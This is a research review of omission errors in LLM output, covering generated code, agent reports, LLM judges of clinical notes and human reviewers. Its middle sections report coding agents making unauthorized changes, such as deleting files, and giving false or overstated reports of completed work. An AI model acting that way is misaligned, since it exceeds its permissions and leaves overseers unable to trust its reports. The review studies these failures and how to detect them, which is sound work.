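Most failures in larger generated programs now appear after the code starts to run. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) examined 446 generated projects and more than 4,500 test logs. Missing dependencies and broken imports kept some projects from running, but more often the program ran and then failed to meet a requirement or crashed during a test. In *WebCompass* (2026), a test of website generation, missing features were the most common error. Missing features and resources that failed to load, such as images, together made up roughly 40% to 55% of the errors for most models. Stronger models had fewer of these failures.

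These studies can find only the omissions that their tests or graders look for. An unwritten requirement is unlikely to have a test, and a model that overlooks a requirement may also leave it out of the tests it writes.

Detailed requirements reduce failures in LLM-generated code. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote and revised Python programs with an LLM, using specifications at three levels of detail. Adding light structure to the specification reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7%. Failures fell by 47.2% when participants had to spell out constraints, edge cases, error handling and what the program must not do.

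Participants without these explicit requirements overestimated the correctness of their code by about 23 percentage points. Participants who had them wrote better code and judged it more cautiously. However, when the researchers changed a requirement, more programs with detailed specifications than without them lost some behavior that had worked before, but each affected program with detailed specifications lost less of it.

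### Missing security checks

People who ask for a program often don't state its security rules. If the request for the transfer function had not mentioned ownership, a strict comparison with the specification would find no omission, even though no bank would accept the code. Security researchers usually count the missing check as an omission anyway, reasoning that the user would expect it.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task required a coding agent (an LLM that can edit files and run commands) to rewrite the affected functions, the affected files, or a larger part of the project. The specifications described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a real attack succeeded against it.

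The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the code was also secure for only 16.4% to 25.1% of tasks. At best, about a third of an agent's working programs were secure. The agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. Everyday code is probably less vulnerable, because the researchers chose tasks with known security risks and favored difficult ones. Still, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports a similar result on other real-world tasks, with exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the working code.

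Models can leave a security check out of their code even when they list it as necessary if asked. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, asked models which security checks belong in a DNS resolver, a program that looks up the internet address for a website's name. To guard against forged replies, a resolver can randomly mix capital and small letters in the name it sends out, then discard any reply with different capitals. Of the 14 models that wrote a resolver, 13 named this check in their answers, but none of the 42 resolvers included it.

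The specification had listed other security rules but not this one. Adding it cut the success rate of the corresponding attack from 100% to 34%, so stating the rule helped but did not guarantee that the program followed it.

General reminders can help too. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) tested three Claude models on four tasks, including a login service and a program that stores uploaded files. When the prompt didn't mention security, the code had 47–88% of the features on a checklist based on SOC 2, a standard for protecting customer data. Adding one sentence describing the data as sensitive and the code as subject to SOC 2 raised this to 86–100%.

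Without a reminder, the models included standard programming protections, such as scrambling stored passwords, but often left out access logs and rules for deleting old data. These omissions caused no errors. The study comes from Vanta, which sells compliance software. It used only one program for each combination of model, task and prompt, so the large effect of the reminder is more convincing than the small differences between models.

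Errors of commission and omission are not always easy to tell apart in generated code. Vanta's checklist treats a download page without an ownership check as an error of commission, because the code exposes people's files. But under the definitions used for the transfer function, the missing check is an omission.

Security scanners can be too strict or too lenient. The study's simple pattern-matching scanner disagreed with an LLM judge on 27 of 216 checklist decisions. In 21 of these, the scanner gave the lower score, often because a value was in a variable or the code solved the problem in an unusual way. But it also approved code that could delete a non-production database without a final backup, because the code calculated the dangerous setting instead of stating it directly.

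A drop in scanner warnings can be hard to interpret. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) tested 400 AI-generated web applications and found that adding a paragraph of security requirements to the prompt reduced the number of findings by about a third. Most of the improvement was in settings that a scanner can see from outside, such as cookie options, so the reduction is weak evidence about whether the applications checked who owned each record.

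### Changes nobody requested

Agents can also do more than the user asked. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) analyzed 7,660 successful patches (sets of code changes) by 18 models. They undid each block of changed lines separately, reran the task's tests, and classed the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

On 500 tasks from real Python projects, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. Most of the extra edits were new tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's patch. On closer examination, 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed what the program did. Agents wrote most of the unneeded code while making the fix itself, and leftover debugging code was rare.

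This method can misclassify a sensible precaution as an unrequested change. If the transfer function did reject negative amounts but no test tried one, every test would still pass after that check was removed. Goel and colleagues therefore ran additional inputs and also counted a block as needed if its effect matched that of the developer's patch. Under this broader rule, agents left more unneeded code than developers did, reversing the earlier result.

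Some unrequested actions never appear in a patch, and the requested code can still pass all its tests after the agent has deleted the wrong file. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents harmless tasks in 500 scenarios where they could also do things the user had not authorized, such as deleting an old configuration file. In one comparison, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. *SNARE* (2026) reports rates from 4.8% to 57.2%, depending on the combination of agent software and model. Both teams designed their scenarios to bring out this behavior, so it is probably less common in ordinary work.

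### Unfinished work reported as finished

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report, which many users read instead of the code. A false claim of completion combines both kinds of error, because the code is missing something and the report contains a false statement that hides the omission.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an LLM to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's work. In 10.2% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent did more than the developer requested, and in 22.6% it gave an inaccurate report. Over time, the share of episodes with unrequested work fell and the share with inaccurate reports rose. The study could not count problems developers never noticed, so it probably misses many silent omissions.

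*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided this limitation by comparing 435 reports with records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. The most common kind of overstatement, making up 32.4% of the 339 claims, was describing work as complete or correct when part of it was missing or still faulty.

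In one case, a user wanted a drop-down list for choosing domains. The agent updated one form, confirmed that the program compiled, and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still used text boxes. In another, an agent successfully ran 225 tests, none of which checked where its changes went, and reported "Done" after sending the changes to the wrong repository.

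A claim of completion gives a checker something specific to verify. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It flagged 87.0% of the unfaithful claims and 2.2% of the faithful ones. The same LLM, given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, flagged 59.7% of the unfaithful claims and 4.2% of the faithful ones.

An omission is no longer silent when the agent admits that it has not finished. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

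## Why automated checkers catch additions and miss omissions

*One note in three* (Fox and colleagues) points out that AI scribes produce so many notes that doctors struggle to check each one properly before signing it. The usual automated safeguard is an LLM judge, but in most tests these judges find additions much more reliably than omissions. Models had trouble finding omissions even in a test where the missing text was easy to identify.

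### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 texts were poems, sequences of numbers and sets of code changes from GitHub. The task doesn't require judging which lines matter, and a simple program could solve it.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code changes. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%.

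Three of the models also tried the opposite task, in which the team inserted lines instead of deleting them:

| Model | Poems, inserted lines | Poems, deleted lines | Code, inserted lines | Code, deleted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 73.5% | 97.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.5% | 30.2% | 92.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5% | 32.8% | 86.2% | 29.0% |

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompt mentioned this, so they were much easier to spot than a plausible false statement in a clinical note.

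Models did worse at identifying missing lines when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that when deletions are frequent, they often fall next to each other, so a model can copy out a whole run of missing lines, whereas isolated deletions interrupt the copying. If the same is true of other texts, a nearly complete document with one omission is among the hardest to check.

A proposed explanation for this difference is the way attention works. For each token it writes, a model compares a numerical "query" with a "key" for every earlier position and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. An inserted line has its own keys, so the model can attend to it directly. A deleted line has keys only in the original, so the model can attend to it there but must then establish that nothing in the edited copy corresponds to it.

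To test this idea, the team put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of underscores also helped, though less. The improvement fits the attention explanation but does not prove it, because showing any reader where to look would help. Nobody can add placeholders to a finished summary without already knowing what is missing, but a system that marks its own gaps as it writes may make them easier for both an automated judge and a person to find.

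In a 2026 rerun, scores were much higher on two of the three kinds of text. Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, had coding agents rebuild the benchmark, once from the original paper and once from a structured description of it. F1 reached 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers in both versions. On code changes, it was 44.7% in the first version and 23.4% in the second. The model no longer missed many deletions there, finding 99.9% and 92.6% of the deleted lines, but it also listed many lines that were still in the text. Its answers averaged 13 and 26 lines per text, when fewer than 4 were missing.

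Some of the improvement came from the procedure. Overall F1 rose from 71.3% and 58.6% in the first full runs to 96.1% and 91.6% after the researchers split the work into batches and checked that each batch was complete.

Even a perfect score on this test would be weak evidence that a model can check summaries. The model receives both versions and the deletions are word for word, so it can compare the texts line by line, but a judge cannot compare a summary with its source that way.

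### Recognizing an item and producing the list

To tell whether anything is missing, a judge must first work out what should be there. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared this ability with recognizing a correct item. They gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit the rule. Across Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The models could interpret the rules correctly, since they scored about 0.99 when they could write the rule as a short program instead.

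The researchers also planted errors in answer keys and had models review the keys. The models caught extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. But they also reported errors in correct keys. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a detection rate of 30 percentage points for extra items and 9 for missing ones. The confidence interval for missing items runs from −1 to 20 points, so the models may have had no real ability to find them.

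A reviewer can challenge an extra item because it is written down, but to find a missing item, the reviewer has to redo the listing task that the first model failed. Chen and colleagues warn that a review process that only removes doubtful items will therefore make omissions worse, as happened when the editor in the earlier example deleted two statements.

Models have a related problem when they write tests for code. Some that were good at judging individual programs (F1 of 0.74 to 0.90) wrote sets of tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the tests enforced requirements that were not in the specification. For the bank transfer function, a model might add a requirement that the function return the new balance. Correct code that returns nothing would then fail the test and be falsely reported as missing something.

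One remedy is to run each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discard any set that rejects it. This cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the test sets survived. Correcting the wrong expected results, using the outputs of a correct program, produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable sets, which still caught about 94% of faulty programs. The models had mostly chosen good test inputs but miscalculated the outputs.

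Most of these experiments used models that answered without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing on the word lists fell from 0.26 to 0.01. For writing tests, Claude Opus's gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but GPT-5.1 showed no improvement. Reasoning therefore seems to help most when a short rule defines what belongs on the list, and there is rarely such a rule for what belongs in a summary.

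### Clinical notes with one known error

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how well LLM judges find each kind of error in clinical notes. The researchers did the study at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and the main method they recommend is their own design. But they released the benchmark, prompts and judgments, so others can check the results.

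Testing the judges first required notes known to be complete. Two public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but an audit by LLMs found at least one material discrepancy between the note and the transcript in all 98 usable pairs. Discrepancies averaged 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A test that treated these notes as correct would therefore penalize accurate judges.

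Instead, the team had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Other models audited the list, which the team then used to repair the clinician's note. To test the extraction, the team ran it on consultations whose facts people had already listed, and it recovered 646 of the 650.

The team then made flawed copies of the repaired notes, each with a single error. In 293 pairs of clean and flawed notes, the team deleted a fact on the list from at least one place in the flawed note. In another 202 pairs, the flawed note contained an added or altered statement. Facts were hard to remove because about a third of them appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed verification, usually because the fact was still in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Of the 293 deletions, 150 removed the fact completely,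 86 left a fragment of it, and 57 left it stated in full elsewhere in the note.

The test used eight judges, one for each combination of three choices. All of them checked whether the transcript supported the note, and half also checked whether the note was complete. Half answered yes or no, and the others gave a score from 0 to 10. Half were asked once, and the others were asked eight times and had their answers combined.

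The main measure is how often a judge rates the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. A judge that always gives both notes the same score gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a note when it saw only that note.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, additions | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
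|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
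| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge did much better on additions than on omissions. Judges checking only for support predictably missed omissions, but asking about completeness helped very little. The two judges that flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged about a third of the perfect ones. Each of the other six flagged both kinds of notes at nearly the same rate, so their flags were almost no evidence that a fact was missing.

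All eight judges used the same GPT model with reasoning turned off. Two of the designs were also run on a Gemini model, where they scored 0.951 and 0.961 on additions and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. The better of the two flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of the clean ones. None of the GPT judges achieved this. Gemini's reasoning could not be turned off completely, so either the reasoning or the model itself could explain the difference.

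The evidence on additions is stronger than the evidence on omissions. The best of the eight designs scored 0.827 on MEDEC, a separate set of medical texts with errors labeled by physicians, but MEDEC contains no omissions. However, Fox and colleagues cite independent work by DeLucia and colleagues, who found that LLM judges were little better than chance at assessing whether medical chatbot answers were complete. This weakness may be specific to models, since doctors in an earlier planted-error study caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

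### Changes that did not help

The researchers tried five kinds of change, including the three choices in the table. On average, asking about completeness raised the paired score for omissions by 0.052, using a numerical score raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. Together they raised the score from 0.500 to 0.634. None of them produced a judge that could separate flawed notes from clean ones at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

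They also changed the wording of a prompt that Composo uses in its product, which contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the share of omissions detected from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% in all three versions, or about one clean note in eight. Adding the instruction was the only wording change that improved detection without more false alarms, but the paired score was still only 0.556.

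Finally, they used GEPA, a program that has an LLM study a judge's mistakes and rewrite its prompt, then keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt improved the paired score by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points below the original on 47 new ones. Another gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, far less than the ordinary variation between runs.

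Letting the judge reason had a larger effect. On the 47 held-out consultations, it raised a simple judge's paired score from 0.570 to 0.670. Scores on additions also rose, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close.

These results suggest that the judge misses omissions because no sentence in the note prompts it to search the transcript for the missing fact. Rewording the question or asking it repeatedly does not add such a sentence.

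### Listing the facts and checking each one

The method that helped most replaces the open question with many specific ones. It has four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. An audit removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest by how much they matter.
3. The judge checks the note for each fact separately and answers whether it is fully present, partly present or absent.
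4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

One test note was missing the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. Asking the judge whether the note is complete gives it no particular reason to think of clindamycin. If the judge has a list of facts to check that includes the allergy, it can search the note for that fact.

This pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes that had an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It caught a higher share of the omissions graded critical (39.7%).

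On the held-out notes, the rule about critical facts in step 4 caught 20.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging the same judge's answers to get the share of facts each note covers, then flagging notes with low coverage, caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. Omissions are hard to detect from coverage because losing one fact from a list of 38 lowers it by less than 3 percentage points, and even a good note leaves out a few minor facts. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%.

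Asking for a separate answer about each fact also helps more than supplying the list of facts. Adding the list to the prompt while still asking for a single overall score raised the paired score only from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate answer for every fact on a similar list, the score reached 0.786.

The single-call version came from GEPA. One of its prompts instructed the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one, but the judge could not do this with reasoning turned off. When the team turned reasoning on, the judge used the same prompt and flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean notes. It caught 58.9% of the critical omissions and cost about a tenth as much per note as the full pipeline. However, it returns only a score, with anything below 10 counted as a flag, while the pipeline names the missing fact so a doctor knows what to look for.

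| Method | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, additions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Checklist of about 25 items | 0.647 | 0.744 | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Simple list of about 62 facts | 0.809 | 0.712 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Four-step pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

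The second step is needed because the simple list included too many minor facts. With that list, the system ranked pairs of notes well, but almost every clean note lacked at least one listed fact, so the system flagged nearly every note.

Both of the better methods still miss most omissions. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of a clinic's 1,000 notes have one omission each. At the measured rates, the single call would flag about 74 of those 200 notes and 50 of the 800 clean ones. The pipeline would flag about 49 flawed notes and 22 clean ones. About 126 flawed notes would therefore pass the single call, or 151 the pipeline, and a doctor might read them less carefully because they had passed.

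The test may favor the pipeline. The researchers created the omissions by using a model to list facts from a transcript and removing one, and the pipeline looks for omissions by making the same kind of list with the same model. Fox and colleagues answer that the simple list, which used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, did about as well on the same held-out pairs (0.801, against 0.786 for a shorter version of the pipeline). The similarity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although every omission in the test still began as an item on a model's list.

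Fox, a physician and the study's lead author, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed. Without knowing which system had given which answer, he sided with the pipeline all ten times. An outside reviewer's judgment would have been more persuasive. Fox agreed less with the pipeline's grading. Of ten missing facts it had rated critical, he rated only one critical at first and six after looking at the context, though he considered all ten clinically important.

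### What the fact lists miss

The pipeline is worse at finding additions than all eight simpler judges, with a paired score of 0.661. This is because it checks whether a note covers the facts on a list, and a note can cover them all and still contain several fabrications, such as a made-up diagnosis.

Listing facts may not be the only cause. A prompt that the researchers wrote by hand to find omissions scored only 0.754 on additions even though it made no separate list, possibly because all eight of its worked examples were about omissions. The single-call version avoids the problem and scored 0.978. Anyone using the pipeline would need a second judge for additions. CARE, another system for checking medical summaries, also flags additions and omissions separately.

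Both methods fail when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes. The single call flagged 4 (7.0%), which is about its false-alarm rate for clean notes.

In 55 of 61 such pairs in the full dataset, the remaining mention of the fact was under a different heading. Arguably these notes omit nothing, since the fact is still there, but if a note mentions an allergy only in the discussion of treatment, a doctor who checks just the allergy section will miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section against its own list of facts, but they have not tried this.

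The thresholds also failed on real output. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their earlier audit, including 87 with a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 and 22.4% of the notes that had passed the audit. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes lack more facts than the repaired ones, so they triggered more flags. Some of the flags on notes that passed probably mark real omissions, because the audit was strict about what it counted as an error.

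After the researchers reset the single call's threshold using the real notes, it detected 32.2% of the verified omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight simple judges detected 29.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. The single call's advantage was smaller than on the constructed notes, and a company would need its own checked notes to find the right threshold. The pipeline's explanations did better. Of the 45 notes with verified omissions that it flagged, 34 had flags that named the same missing fact as the audit, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

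### Other ways to make an omission checkable

Schumacher and colleagues used fact lists several years earlier in MED-OMIT. Their system lists the facts in a conversation between a patient and a doctor, then identifies the ones that a summary of the patient's history leaves out. To weight each missing fact, it simulates a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, and measures the fact's importance to that list. A fact that helps distinguish between possible conditions gets a high weight. The results broadly agreed with clinical experts' judgments.

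MED-OMIT judges a fact's importance by its use in reaching a diagnosis, while the pipeline applies a written grading guide. Without such a guide, two leading models barely agreed on how serious the same omissions were (a kappa of 0.177). With the guide, two models reached 0.662. The pipeline raises a flag only for critical facts, so inconsistent grades would make its flags inconsistent. Weighting facts by their use in diagnosis can underrate those that matter only for treatment, such as whether the patient can swallow tablets.

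*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions by changing the source. It replaces one fact with a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the same summary. In the paper's example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" becomes "nearly two thirds". The probability should fall if the summary mentions three quarters, but change little if the summary doesn't mention the schools' performance at all.

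The method calculates the average log-probability of the summary's tokens given each version of the source:

ℓ(S | X) = (1 ÷ T) × the sum of log P(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) over all T tokens

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

S is the summary, sₜ is its t-th token, X is the original source and X′ is the source with the fact replaced. In an invented example, a summary that includes the fact scores −1.20 with the original source and −1.45 with the altered one, so Δ is 0.25. A summary without the fact scores −1.20 and −1.22, so Δ is 0.02. A small Δ suggests an omission. The method averages Δ over up to three replacements to reduce the effect of any one odd choice.

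The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary of each pair lacked a particular fact. The method scored 0.764 to 0.825 with four open-weight models, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the methods that only compared texts scored 0.640, but several of those were small models or local adaptations of published tools, so the comparison doesn't show that the method beats a current LLM judge. Deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it. This resembles contrastive conditioning, which Vamvas and Sennrich used for translations.

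The scores depend heavily on wording. Rewording the fact in the source without changing its meaning often changed the summary's probability. Subtracting this effect lowered the scores to between 0.591 and 0.624. A summary can cover a fact in its own words, so a detector that responds to wording will make mistakes on good paraphrases.

COVERAGE-TRACE also tests only the facts it is given, so it could replace the third step of the pipeline, in which the judge looks for each fact, but not the steps that produce the list of facts. Translation largely avoids this problem because the source can serve as the list.

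### Software bug reports

Bug reports offer some evidence from outside medicine. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarize 80 reports from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Each summary had three sections: the steps that reproduce the bug, what happens, and what should happen instead. The prompt told the model not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" for any section the report had no information on.

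Three of the researchers labeled the results. About 47.9% were incomplete and 12.3% contained fabricated content. The length limit probably contributed to the omissions, since it was 90 tokens for some summaries and 180 for the rest. A developer who gets an incomplete list of steps may be unable to reproduce the bug and may then close the report as invalid.

The team also trained smaller language models to detect errors it had planted in summaries. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.89 for deciding whether a summary contained an error, 0.83 for identifying the affected section and 0.84 for naming the type of error. The fixed sections probably help, because each is meant to contain a particular kind of information. But these scores average over error types, so they do not show whether the detector finds omissions as well as fabrications. The planted errors may also be easier to recognize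 than the ones models make on their own, as Fox and colleagues found when they moved from constructed notes to real ones.

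## What human reviewers catch

A person is usually the last to check an AI-drafted note, translation or program before anyone relies on it. Fox and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the LLM judges, miss both kinds of error about equally often. They did not test human reviewers on this themselves. The comparison rests on one experiment by another team, and they call it "indicative only".

### Twenty doctors and four flawed drafts

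Many American health systems use LLMs to draft replies to messages patients send through an online portal. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues examined how well doctors check these drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. They counted an error as caught only if the reply the physician sent no longer contained it.

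On average, physicians let 66.6% of the flawed drafts through, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors and reports that five physicians caught the reply that overlooked diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error, so between five and seven fixed each one:

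| Error in the draft | Kind | Physicians who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled drug name | Factual | 5–7 of 20 |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Factual | 5–7 of 20 |
| No response to signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | 5–7 of 20 |
| No response to signs of ketoacidosis in a child | Omission | 5 of 20 |

Physicians therefore caught 25% to 35% of the factual errors and 25% to 30% of the omissions. The combination closest to the average miss rate of 66.6% is 15 physicians missing the ketoacidosis and 13 missing each of the other errors, which gives 54 misses in 80 chances, or 67.5%. The best estimates are then the top of both ranges, 35% for factual errors (14 of 40) and 30% for omissions (12 of 40).

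These rates are similar, but the experiment was too small to show that doctors catch both kinds of error equally well. If all 80 decisions were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about 22% to 50% for factual errors and from 18% to 45% for omissions. Doctors might catch omissions up to 15 percentage points more often than factual errors, or factual errors up to 25 points more often than omissions. The experiment had 40 decisions about each kind of error, but a study would need roughly 330 independent decisions about each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 35% and 25%.

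The decisions were not independent, either, because all the physicians saw the same four errors. Recruiting 200 more doctors would give a very precise detection rate for those four errors but little information about factual errors or omissions in general. If the researchers had planted a tenfold overdose instead of a misspelled drug name, and 15 of the 20 physicians had caught it, the detection rate for factual errors would have been 55%. The same doctors would then have looked much better at finding factual errors than omissions.

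The finding that most physicians missed most of these errors is more reliable, because it held for all four drafts. For each flawed draft, 65% to 75% of physicians left the error in, and 35% to 45% sent the draft without changing a word. At least a fifth must therefore have edited each draft and still sent the error, so an edit is poor evidence that someone has checked a text. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

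### What counted as an omission

Fox and colleagues describe the physicians as reviewing without the source document, but the physicians did see the patient's message with each draft. They could notice the ketoacidosis if they recognized the child's symptoms. The draft lacked a warning that the child might need urgent care. Omitting such a warning is different from omitting a fact, such as an allergy the patient mentioned, and is closer to the "omissions" in *First, do NOHARM*, where a model fails to recommend an appropriate action.

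The ketoacidosis omission was only partly silent. The draft gave general information about stomach viruses, so a doctor who suspected something worse could object to that misleading passage. The two factual errors are also unusual, because a doctor can spot a misspelled drug name or outdated vaccine advice from general knowledge, without checking anything about the patient. None of the four errors resembles an invented diagnosis of diabetes in a note that otherwise looks right.

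Doctors who review their own scribe notes were present at the consultation and may remember what the patient told them. These physicians did not know the patients, so a planted-error study like this one could underestimate how many omissions doctors notice in their own notes. But four bad drafts in 18 is a high rate for a product in daily use, and reviewers may pay less attention when errors are rarer. Biro and colleagues suspect that attention slipped even in their experiment, because most of the drafts were fine.

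### Radiologists proofreading reports

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted many more errors. Their test set had 100 Chinese emergency reports, 50 correct and 50 with a total of 64 errors. Twelve radiologists read all 100. The errors included 12 "omissions" (deleted words or missing findings), 8 "insertions" (wrong or substituted words) and 18 confusions of left and right or similar positions. The rest were spelling mistakes and miscellaneous errors, such as wrong units.

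Adding up the results for individual readers gives these detection rates:

| Radiologists | Omissions | Insertions | Wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four seniors | 36/48 (75.0%) | 28/32 (87.5%) | 63/72 (87.5%) |
| Four attendings | 32/48 (66.7%) | 19/32 (59.4%) | 54/72 (75.0%) |
| Four residents | 21/48 (43.8%) | 13/32 (40.6%) | 41/72 (56.9%) |
| All twelve | 89/144 (61.8%) | 60/96 (62.5%) | 158/216 (73.1%) |

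The radiologists wrongly flagged between 2% and 8% of the reports, so they were not finding errors by flagging everything. Individual readers found between 5 (42%) and 11 (92%) of the 12 omissions. The abstract gives one resident a rate of 25%, but no radiologist in the detailed results is below 42%.

Omissions and insertions have almost the same overall detection rate, which seems to support Fox and colleagues. But a report that names the wrong side also contains a false statement, and counting these errors with the insertions raises the detection rate for false statements to 69.9%, eight points above the rate for omissions. This result also depends on a small number of errors. Replacing one insertion that nobody noticed with one that everyone noticed would raise the insertion rate by 12.5 points.

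The labels are also a problem because Shen and colleagues count any deleted words as an omission. Their example is a report that reads "fracture" instead of "no fracture". That deletion creates a false statement, as in the earlier smoking example, so some of the 12 omissions may really have been additions.

Even a true omission could leave a contradiction in the text. A radiology report has a section describing what the images show, followed by an "impression" that gives the conclusions. In one of the paper's examples, the first section mentions thickened, fluid-filled sinuses, but the impression reads "Normal study". A careful reader can find the error by comparing the two sections, without seeing the scan. If the radiologist had left the sinuses out of both sections, they would have been consistent, and comparing them could not have revealed the omission.

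Under these conditions, the LLM DeepSeek-R1 found all 12 omissions but only 4 of the 8 insertions after seeing six example reports. LLM judges usually catch insertions more often than omissions. Without the examples, DeepSeek-R1 found only 3 of the omissions. Half of the radiologists worked under conditions meant to imitate the LLM's test with examples. They caught far more wrong-side errors than the other half (85% versus 61%), but about the same share of omissions (63% versus 61%) and exactly the same share of insertions. Since the two groups were different people, the comparison is only suggestive.

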